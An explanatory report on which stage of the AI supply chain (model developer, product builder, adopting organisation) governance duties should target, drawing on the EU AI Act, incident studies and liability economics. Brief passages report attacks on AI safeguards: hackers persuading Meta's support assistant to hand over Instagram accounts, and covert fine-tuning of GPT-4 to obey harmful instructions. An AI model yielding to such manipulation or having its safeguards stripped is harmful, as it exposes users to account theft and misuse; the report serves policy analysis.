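# Where to govern AI: model development, product building and organisational adoption

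## The three stages and who acts at each

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, company safeguards and outside checks that limit the harm AI can do. Most of these measures apply to organisations, and several organisations usually handle an AI product before it affects anyone. One trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product in its work. A legislator who wants to stop hiring software from rejecting applicants unfairly can put a duty on any of the three, and each knows and controls different things.

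A *model developer* trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. A *product builder* makes an application out of its own or another firm's model. An *adopting organisation*, such as an employer, hospital, bank or public body, uses the application.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses different names for these actors. Under *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the model developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The product builder is the "provider" of an AI system, and also a "downstream provider" when it integrates a model into that system. The adopting organisation is the "deployer". "Provider" therefore covers two stages, so a duty on providers is unclear unless it specifies whether they provide a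 model or a system. Academic papers use other terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the product builder the deployer and the adopting organisation the user. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developers" for anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed.

### From training to a rejected application

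Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm pays for access to it and uses it to build a tool that scores CVs, and a retail chain buys the tool. A recruiter at the chain interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores and does not contact the others.

The laboratory chooses the training data, the amount of computing power, the requests the model should refuse and the tests it must pass before release. It need not consider hiring when making these choices. Language models learn mainly by predicting missing words in very large amounts of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this produces an internal representation of language, which the model can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. The laboratory can inspect its data, the model and the test results, but it cannot see the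 chain's vacancies, its applicants or the cut-off at twenty.

Its tests also reveal little about how a general-purpose model will perform a specific task. An older, task-specific hiring model learns to predict one outcome from labelled examples, so evaluators can hold back some of the examples and count how many the model gets right. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such built-in target. Evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and a good result is weak evidence about how the model will score CVs for shop managers.

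The software firm decides that the model will score applicants. It writes the standing instructions that go to the model with each CV, picks the scoring scale and designs the screen the recruiter sees. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset, perhaps of past hiring decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation fix the system's "intended purpose", and a purpose such as hiring or credit scoring can make the system high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk use.

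The software firm can test the whole tool on sample CVs, which the laboratory cannot do, but it knows the model mostly through the laboratory's documentation. Williams and colleagues warn that such a firm may damage a model's safeguards without noticing, and they cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets damaged them. The firm also may not learn what its customers do with the scores.

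The retail chain decides which jobs to use the tool for, where to put the cut-off and whether anyone reads the applications below it. It meets the applicants, receives their complaints and later sees how well the people it hired perform. Reed and colleagues observe that adopting organisations understand their own use best but may not know about failures that firms earlier in the supply chain have already found. They say this is because firms keep what they know confidential, a firm may not realise it has created a risk, and some risks arise only from how separately built parts interact.

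Having a human recruiter in the process does not remove the difficulty. Reed and colleagues note that people who work with automated recommendations may come to rubber-stamp them. Similarly, the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), say that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. The rejected applicant may not know that a tool scored them, let alone whose model it uses.

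### How roles merge and split

Real supply chains often have fewer firms than this, or more. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain* set out seven arrangements:

- **Internal deployment.** One company writes, trains and uses its own model, as when a warehouse operator allocates tasks to its staff.
- **Contracting.** A contractor builds a custom model for one client, such as a fraud detector for a bank.
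- **Restricted access.** A company sells the use of a model through an application or a programming interface. Clients send inputs and get outputs back.
- **Software with training code.** The vendor sells software, the client adds its own data, and the software trains a model automatically. US colleges set tuition with products of this kind.
- **Online learning.** The model keeps adjusting to its users' data, as a voice assistant adjusts to a speaker.
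- **Fine-tuning.** A second developer obtains the model itself and trains it further.
- **Integration.** A developer combines several models in one product, such as exam-monitoring software that analyses video, sound and typing.

Brookings considered restricted access and software with training code the most worrying for consequential decisions. A client with restricted access can barely examine the model, and the company that sells the access knows little about how the client uses the results. Training code is worse because the vendor never sees the data or the finished model, and the client usually cannot see the code. The hiring tool involves restricted access twice, between the laboratory and the software firm and between the software firm and the retailer.

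A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is both model developer and product builder, and the Act's definition of a downstream provider expressly includes a firm that integrates its own model. If the retailer's recruiter pastes CVs into that chatbot, no separate firm has designed a hiring product, so it is harder to say who chose the purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines lean towards attributing that choice to the laboratory. According to DLA Piper (2026), they in effect presume that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has taken clear and consistent steps to exclude them in all its documentation. A line in the terms of service may not be enough, particularly if the company advertises its chatbot to personnel departments.

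Combining roles can also change who supervises a system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now has sole authority over a system when the same corporate group supplies both the system and the model it runs on, with exceptions mainly where a sector has its own supervisor. The AI Office could therefore supervise a CV scorer built by the model's developer, while a national authority supervises an identical one built by an independent firm.

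Employers can also be providers. A retailer that builds a scoring tool on a bought-in model for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts the builder's own first use as "putting into service". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the Act's rules on when an organisation that modifies a system becomes its provider. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) came out in June.

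The middle of the chain can also split among several intermediaries. Reed and colleagues describe them working in sequence or in parallel, much as component makers do in manufacturing. A cloud company might host the model, a specialist might fine-tune it on employment records, a software firm might build it into a recruitment product, and an agency might run that product for the employer. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. They also cite a count of more than 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A rule for everyone in the middle of the chain would have to work at that scale.

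### Server access and open weights

The way the laboratory provides the model to the product builder strongly affects what each can do afterwards. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. With server access, the weights stay on machines the laboratory controls, and the hiring tool sends each CV there and receives a score back. With an open-weight model, the software firm downloads the weights and runs them wherever it likes.

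A developer that keeps the weights can log requests, filter them, change the model for all customers at once and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The EU's legislators took account of this difference when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council suggest that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. They also say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

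Server access limits what the product builder can learn about the model. The software firm can send in thousands of test CVs, but it cannot examine the weights, and the laboratory may replace the model underneath the product. With open weights, the firm can keep one version unchanged and study it closely. Williams and colleagues think a firm with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tuned through an interface, although the same access permits deeper changes and leaves the original developer with less oversight.

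Both arrangements have exceptions. Researchers have covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface so that it would act on harmful instructions. And a firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still sends its text to someone else's server, but the host has the controls instead of the laboratory that trained the model.

### The AI Act's layers and their dates

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The law therefore now has duties at all three stages, as well as bans and transparency rules that apply across them. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below follow the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline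 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later deadline for older models comes from Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, and the date for impact assessments comes from Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

| Layer | Kind of duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (provider of a general-purpose model) | Documentation and information for firms that build on the model; testing and security for models with systemic risk, the most capable class | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
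| Product builder (provider of a high-risk system) | Design requirements and an assessment of conformity | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Adopting organisation (deployer of a high-risk system) | Duties on how it uses the system; for certain deployers in listed uses, a fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
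| Banned practices (providers and deployers) | Prohibition of nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 for eight; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, on non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material |
| Transparency (mainly product builders) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market |

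In December 2026, the laboratory in the hiring tool example already has duties that the Commission can enforce, but the software firm and the retailer have another year before the high-risk rules apply to them, and possibly much longer. If the firm lawfully sells even one copy before 2 December 2027, the Omnibus exempts that system and later copies of it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

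### Governance leverage

To compare duties at different stages one needs a measure of what they achieve. *Governance leverage* is the amount by which an intervention at a given stage reduces expected harm, both in total and per unit of cost. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all of them:

expected harm = Σ (probability × severity)

leverage in total = expected harm without the intervention − expected harm with it

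leverage per unit of cost = leverage in total ÷ cost of the intervention

The two measures can rank the same options differently. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year across all the employers that use it (the figures are invented). Retraining the model would prevent 300 of those rejections for €3 million, or 100 per million euros. A better test by the software firm would prevent 200 for €500,000, or 400 per million euros. The test would prevent fewer rejections in total but four times as many per euro. Doing both might prevent fewer than 500, since some applicants would benefit from either. Retraining might also help people affected by other products built on the same model, and a fair count would include them.

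A risk can originate at one stage, cause harm at another and be best stopped at a third, and confusing these makes it easy to misjudge who has leverage. For example, the model may have picked up a tendency from its training text to rate unbroken careers more highly. The risk then originates with the laboratory, and the harm appears at the retailer when a parent returning from leave gets no interview. Yet the software firm may be best placed to act, because it can test pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and correct the scoring for every client at once. The laboratory may never learn of the problem, and the retailer sees only its own applicants.

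If the retailer uses a tool designed for warehouse jobs to shortlist managers, the risk and the harm both arise at the adoption stage, and the retailer can prevent the harm by not using the tool that way. The software firm might still prevent it more reliably by restricting the job types the tool accepts.

Stopping a harm takes both knowledge of the risk and the power to act on it, but often one firm in the chain has the knowledge and another has the power. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law that puts the whole burden on one firm will make it answer for things it could neither know nor control. Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at the entire "risk chain" of a particular use, because rules for general-purpose models tend to rely on technical measures such as computing power, which are poor guides to harm in hiring or lending. Williams and colleagues are more favourable to rules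 for model developers, who generally have the resources to act effectively. The groups disagree partly because they consider different harms. Williams and colleagues are concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons and image abuse, where a model's capabilities matter a great deal whatever product it is in.

A regulator may also lack authority over the stage with the best chance of stopping a harm. Brookings reported that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had some authority to investigate employers that used machine learning in hiring but could not directly investigate the vendors of their software. Yet there was a general consensus that the vendors were a significant, if not the key, part of the bias problem.

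## Tracing a harm to the stage where it arose

Before a regulator can decide what to require of vendors of hiring software, someone has to trace individual cases of bias from the person harmed back to the decision that made the harm possible. A general belief that vendors cause much of the bias is not specific enough to base requirements on.

There has been little official guidance on how to trace a harm to the stage where it arose. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root causes. But according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the EU had not yet described how to do this analysis. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues labelled 9,001 AI incidents and published the codebook they used, which is a practical starting point.

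### The tracing procedure

The first five steps below adapt that codebook. It stops at naming the parties and the circumstances, so the sixth step is an addition.

1. Name the harm and who suffered it. Record what happened and leave out what might have happened. An allegation in a lawsuit counts, but should keep that label.
2. Name the system and what it did. Note the purpose its builder gave it, and whether someone used it for something else.
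3. Name the user, meaning the organisation that ran the system on other people. Note whether a person there reviewed each output before it took effect. A private individual is not a deployer under the AI Act.
4. Name the builder, the firm that put the system on the market or into service under its own name.
5. Name the component that failed, and only then its supplier. The product in the headline may not be the part at fault.
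6. Ask at which stage a different decision would have prevented the harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues require a supporting quotation for every label. If there is none, the label must be "unknown". This rule matters most at the fifth step, where it is easy to blame a well-known model that nobody has shown to be at fault.

The sixth question often has more than one answer. The harm arose at the stage where a decision introduced the fault, but anyone who could have caught the fault at a later stage also missed a chance. An investigator should record the decision and the missed chances, along with what each organisation knew at the time.

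Three incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues describe show how far the procedure can trace a harm. In April 2026 hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The victims included the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora. Meta had both built and deployed the assistant. One incident database lists the hackers as deployers too, but Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta, whose system the hackers exploited. The identity check failed. A model that was harder to persuade might have refused some requests, but an identity check outside the assistant's control could have blocked them whatever the assistant answered. On that reading, the harm arose in product building, when Meta gave the assistant power over account recovery without such a check.

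In the second case, the harm arose in the model. In 2020 Stanford researchers tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recordings. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic models, the parts that interpret sound. A firm that built one of these systems into a product could have measured the gap, but could not have avoided it by switching to another of the five.

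In the third case, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The machine's maker might have prevented this with a better design, or Amazon might have done so by keeping pressurised cans away from the machine. The incident record does not include the maker's name or a description of the fault, so the sixth question cannot be answered.

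### Sorting risks by stage

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete list of AI risks. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, classified by effect and by cause. The effects fall into seven domains and 24 narrower types, such as privacy loss or fraud. The classification by cause shows whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

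Neither classification records which organisation made the decision. The "human" label covers a developer who chooses poor training data as well as a customer who misuses the finished product. In 21% of the coded risks, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and an AI system. The sorting below therefore applies the sixth question to the repository's risk types.

| Stage | Risks that usually arise there | Decisions that could prevent them |
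|---|---|---|
| Model development | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks; behaviour that conflicts with users' goals; bias learned from training data; unsafe testing | What to train on, how to isolate a model during tests, whether to release it |
| Product building | Weak security; excessive permissions; faults where the model connects to other software | What the system may do without approval, which inputs it trusts, which uses it allows |
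| Organisational adoption | Over-reliance on outputs; a poor fit between tool and task; misuse by staff | Whether to use the tool for this task, who checks its output, when to stop using it |

Dangerous capabilities belong to the model development stage because training creates them. A product builder can restrict what its own customers do with a model, but it cannot stop another firm from offering the same model without restrictions. The repository's definition covers harm by malicious people, by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and by plain failure, so a capability can be a risk before anyone decides to misuse it.

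Unsafe testing also belongs there, although it looks like a problem of use. A developer that connects an unreleased model to the internet during a test can harm outsiders before it has any customers. In the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, a provider that runs its own pre-release test is also the deployer, and an outside researcher who tests a product already on the market is a deployer too. The "deployer" in an incident record is therefore not always a business that adopted the system for its work.

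Harm from over-reliance is harder to trace to one stage because it also requires an error by the system. When a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot made up, the model produced the falsehood, the product may have presented it without a warning, and the lawyer did not look the cases up. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) allows for such overlap. Its survey lists 14 ways generative AI can fail, including false statements by the system and a user's failure to review its output in professional work. Respondents mark every failure that might explain a scenario and then choose the best explanation. The harm from the made-up citations most plausibly arose at adoption, since lawyers have a duty to check what they file and know that chatbots invent sources. The case for blaming the product is stronger if its builder sold it as a reliable tool for legal research.

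Two large groups of incidents fit the three stages badly. The first is deliberate misuse by outsiders. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 3,828 (43%) involved malicious actors, and in 1,706 of these the reports named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that malicious use is a common cause of harm from generative AI. A person who makes a fake nude image of a classmate is a private user and has no duties as a deployer. A gang that runs voice-cloning scams for money can count as a deployer under the codebook, but it will not carry out a risk assessment. Duties on adopting organisations do little to prevent either kind of misuse, so the remaining places to intervene are the model developer, the product builder and the platforms that carry the content.

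The other group consists of systems that worked as intended and still caused harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. This could have happened without any component failing, so the fifth step may produce no result. The sixth step still produces one, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, decided to change the ranking and could have tested the effect on news outlets first.

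### Incident counts and company filings

No large study has yet counted AI incidents by the stage at which they arose. The closest is by Allmendinger and colleagues, who studied whether companies had warned investors about a kind of AI harm before it happened. They pooled reports from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and an OECD monitor, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They used two language models to label the incidents, and a human coder who checked 100 of them agreed closely with the main model.

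For each incident, they identified the provider and the deployer by the AI Act's definitions, using the press articles rather than the databases' own labels. The two language models agreed well on the provider, with scores of 0.86 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores for the deployer varied more, from 0.66 to 0.84.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies. They found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after the event, and checked whether its filings mentioned that type of risk. In half of these cases (950), neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned it.

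The study also records the layer at which each harm first arose. Leaving aside seven incidents whose risk type the company had dropped from its later filings, the matched incidents divide as follows:

| Layer | Where the harm first arose | Incidents | Risk type missing from filings before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In the system's own outputs or behaviour | 1,107 | 44% |
| Human interaction | Where people use or meet the system | 472 | 58% |
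| Systemic | In labour markets, institutions, the flow of information or the environment | 315 | 60% |

The layers do not correspond to stages, so capability failures are not always the model developer's responsibility, nor human-interaction failures always the adopting organisation's. The Instagram takeovers fall under human interaction, although a product-design decision could have prevented them. A capability failure shows in what the system did, but any of the three kinds of organisation may have caused it. The warehouse accident falls under capability, although Amazon may have been able to avoid it. An incident in August 2023, when Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image to users' feeds, also falls under capability. Snap attributed it to a software glitch, which could have been anywhere in the product.

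The results by company role correspond more closely to the stages. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can omit risks specific to AI, including the risk that a provider changes the system without telling the deployer.

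The figures may also reflect which companies fill which role. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. It would normally count only as the provider in crashes of privately driven cars, because private drivers are not deployers, so its high disclosure rate probably raises the 58%. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, which include injuries to workers in its own warehouses. Five companies account for 76% of all the matched incidents, so the disclosure habits of a few firms can change the averages substantially.

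Disclosure is a weak sign that a company understands a risk. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, the matching passage in the company's filing was "AI algorithms may be flawed." Almost half of the valid matches in a sample of 94 were this general. Companies reported the incident themselves in under 2% of cases. Companies began to disclose a type of AI risk on 972 occasions, only 6% of which came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many companies added AI to their lists of risks at about the same time.

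The data are least informative about model developers whose models run inside other firms' products. Allmendinger and colleagues left component suppliers out of their main count, and adding them brought in only 53 more incidents. Models may seldom cause the incidents, but the number could also be low because incident reports often do not mention which model a product uses and several leading developers filed no reports with the Commission in the period studied. OpenAI alone appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but the comparison with filings excludes it.

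### Why recorded incidents follow deployment

The MIT AI Risk Repository also runs an incident tracker, which uses a language model to apply the repository's categories to reports in the AI Incident Database. It classifies only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, and its timeline shows no more than a few percent in any year. Under the same classification, the AI Incident Database lists 958 incidents after deployment, 22 before and 8 that fit neither.

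This does not necessarily mean that developers cause almost nothing or that the law should concentrate on use. A model that nobody outside the laboratory has used has had little opportunity to hurt anyone, and journalists have little to report about it. "After deployment" is also a broad category. Slattery and colleagues took deployment to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using a product, so the category includes both a fault that a laboratory trained into a model years earlier and a mistake a recruiter made this morning.

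MIT describes the label in two ways. The definition in the AI Incident Database refers to when a risk occurs, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) refers to the stage from which the harm stems. If the label measured where harm stems from, the 2% would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The same classification attributes 253 of the 988 incidents to a lack of capability or robustness and 115 to unfair discrimination. Many such faults must exist before release, as the gap between Black and white speakers did in the speech recognition systems.

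The label for cause is also a poor guide to the stage where a harm arose. In 699 of the 988 incidents, the classifier labels the AI system itself as the cause. A regulator cannot place a duty on a system, and that label does not show whether the developer, the product builder or the organisation that ran the system should have acted differently.

The main difficulty with the 2% is what the label measures, and a better classifier would not remove it. The classifier's accuracy is a smaller worry. In the June pilot, two reviewers labelled ten incidents independently, and MIT compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers then agreed on. Ten incidents are too few to settle much, but every model matched the agreed causal labels, which include timing, more closely than the reviewers had matched each other. The reviewers agreed only fairly well on how severe a harm was and moderately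 on its risk level under the AI Act.

A better label would also not make up for the incidents that never enter the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues note that their sources depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Rejected applicants who do not know that a tool scored them cannot tell a journalist about it. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, which may partly explain why video generation is the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker. The databases also omit harms that a safeguard prevented, and they do not count how often people use each system without trouble. An increase in recorded incidents can therefore result from more dangerous systems, more use or more reporters covering the subject. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will fill few of these gaps for the public, since the reports go to authorities.

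### Expert opinion on responsibility

Experts can consider risks that have not yet produced incidents. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risk types from the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three.

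The experts rated seven types of actor, which overlap with the three stages but do not match them:

| Actor in the Delphi study | Definition | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI developer | Creates general-purpose foundation models | Model development |
| Specialised AI developer | Creates AI systems for specific applications or industries | Mostly product building |
| AI deployer | Puts AI into products or services, for its own use or for customers | Product building or adoption |
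| AI user | Uses or relies on AI without significantly changing it | Adoption, or private use |
| AI infrastructure provider | Supplies computing power, cloud services or data | Supports all three |
| AI governance actor | Makes or enforces laws, standards or guidelines | Outside the chain |
| Affected stakeholder | Feels the effects of AI decisions or outputs indirectly | Outside the chain |

Saeri and colleagues defined an actor's responsibility for a risk as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should take the lead on the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Experts gave one rating for all three, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated vulnerability, meaning an actor's exposure and sensitivity to a risk, on a similar scale.

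General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors did on most of them. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3. But users and affected stakeholders scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4.

The experts explained the pattern in their written comments. One wrote that developers choose the model's design and default settings, which shape everything it produces. Another compared AI with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene. Several argued that only governments could protect the public or align companies' incentives with the public's interests. One wrote that affected people lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible would add to the harm.

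Saeri and colleagues add that one safeguard in a model can reduce many risks at once, and that for the most serious risks a deployer or user would act too late or on too small a scale. But a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit, so they want regulation, liability or insurance to change developers' incentives. They also want other actors to provide further layers of defence, rather than relying on developers alone.

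This is a reasonable argument for duties on model developers where a model's capabilities are the danger. The ratings are less informative for other risks. A developer could score 5 on a risk because it has the money and engineers to deal with it, even if the harm comes from a hospital's careless use, and nobody can now separate the three parts of the rating. The deployer category also includes both firms that sell AI products and employers that use them, so the study cannot show whether experts would rather place a duty on a software firm or on the retailer that buys its hiring tool.

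How important adoption appears also depends on what the experts were asked. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by expected severity over five years, on a scale that ran up to catastrophe. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. A legislator will look mainly at model developers if they rank risks by their worst outcomes, but has more reason to look at workplaces if they care more about frequent, smaller harms.

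The panel has biases. Its members specialise in AI risk, most work in North America or Europe, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also think that much of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, such as how much blame to assign to a distant cause, and that more incident data would not resolve it. They did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost. The ratings show whom experts expect to act, but do not estimate how much harm a duty on any of these actors would prevent.

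## Comparing the stages as places to intervene

A legislator can use six tests to judge how much harm a duty at each stage would prevent and how much burden it would impose. The table applies them to the CV-scoring tool.

| Test | Laboratory | Software firm | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it control the cause? | Training data, refusals | Scoring, inputs, screen design | Choice of jobs, cut-off, human review |
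| Does it know the context? | Hardly | The intended use, but not each vacancy | Best of the three |
| How many like it must comply? | A handful | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| What does compliance cost? | Much per firm, little in total | In between | Little per firm, much in total |
| Can later actors undo the measure? | Yes, by fine-tuning or switching models | Partly, by using the tool for other jobs | No later firm can, but staff can ignore it |
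| Can a regulator check it? | Few firms, hard technical questions | Yes, by testing the product | Only by visiting many workplaces |

Control and knowledge often lie with different organisations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a voluntary rule for such cases. Under this rule, an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or substantially more of these than others in the chain. Two organisations can both qualify, so the rule does not always assign a task to a single organisation.

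The number of actors matters because a regulator has to reach each of them. Ritchie (2026), in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for a British regulator of the most powerful models because government could ask the leading companies once to make their models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The alternative is to ask intermediaries thousands of times, though they have neither the expertise nor the means. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks, but it fails for the retailer's cut-off at twenty applicants because the regulator would be asking the laboratory, which could do nothing about the cut-off.

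A rule can also put people off using AI, so that they lose its benefits. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking or insurance. They think an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer they imagine is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted as a user, but a larger employer would still have had to work out whether it needed an assessment.

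A duty is also less useful if organisations at later stages can undo its effect. A software firm can weaken a laboratory's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which is why Williams and colleagues set out possible duties for firms that modify models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that developers of open-weight models would find it very hard, if not impossible, to meet duties covering downstream use.

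*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the computing power used in training as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect problems even with this measure, because a company could stay under a threshold by disputing whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. At the adoption stage, a log can show that a recruiter opened a rejected application, but not that the recruiter considered it.

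### The least-cost avoider

In the economics of liability, the standard answer to who should pay for an accident is the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, trace the idea to a 1970 work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If bargaining were free, everyone involved would agree in advance that whoever could prevent the accident at least cost should do so. Because it isn't, a court should bring about the same result by making that party liable.

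Suppose, using invented figures, that the CV scorer marks down applicants with career gaps. The software firm could correct this for €20,000, while its 100 customers would each have to spend €5,000 rereading the affected CVs. The software firm is therefore the least-cost avoider. If the customers still reread the CVs after the firm has corrected the scorer, they waste €500,000 in total.

The principle works only for a certain kind of accident. Let *x* be what the software firm spends on care, *y* what the employer spends, and L(*x*, *y*) the expected loss that remains. The best outcome is the one with the lowest total:

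x + y + L(x, y)

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) distinguishes *alternative care*, where more spending on care by one party makes the other's spending less productive, from *joint care*, where it makes the other's more productive. The career gap is a case of alternative care. Joint care is also common. For example, an explanation beside each score is useless unless a recruiter reads it, and a recruiter can hardly question a score without one. The least-cost avoider principle fits the extreme form of alternative care, in which one party should take care and the other should spend nothing. Under joint care, a court that looks for a single least-cost avoider will leave one party with no reason to take care.

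Even with alternative care, the principle can fail if firms do not know each other's costs. Suppose a fault will cause harm of 100. The software firm could prevent it for 60, but thinks there is an even chance that a court would later find the employer the cheaper avoider. Prevention would bring society a net gain of 40, but the firm would be spending 60 to avoid an expected liability of 50, so it does nothing. The employer may reason in the same way. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety", in which both parties do too little because each one's care lowers the expected liability of both.

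A fine for breaking a rule of conduct avoids the problem, because a firm pays it whether or not an accident follows. This is an argument for setting specific duties in advance at each stage that should act, rather than leaving the matter to lawsuits. The argument assumes an ideal regulator, and Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they leave out the danger of industry capturing it.

Splitting every loss in fixed shares does not help much. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that if a party always bears 40% of a loss, it gains only 40 cents from each euro of harm it prevents, so it spends too little on prevention. Negligence rules do better in their analysis. A court sets a standard of care for each party, and if only one party meets its standard, the other bears the whole loss, so both have reason to comply. But courts must set the standards at the right level, which Schäfer and Schönenberger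 consider very difficult. Some losses remain even when everyone has taken due care. Tort law has traditionally put these entirely on the injurer or the victim, and *Sharing Residual Liability* examines the case for dividing them.

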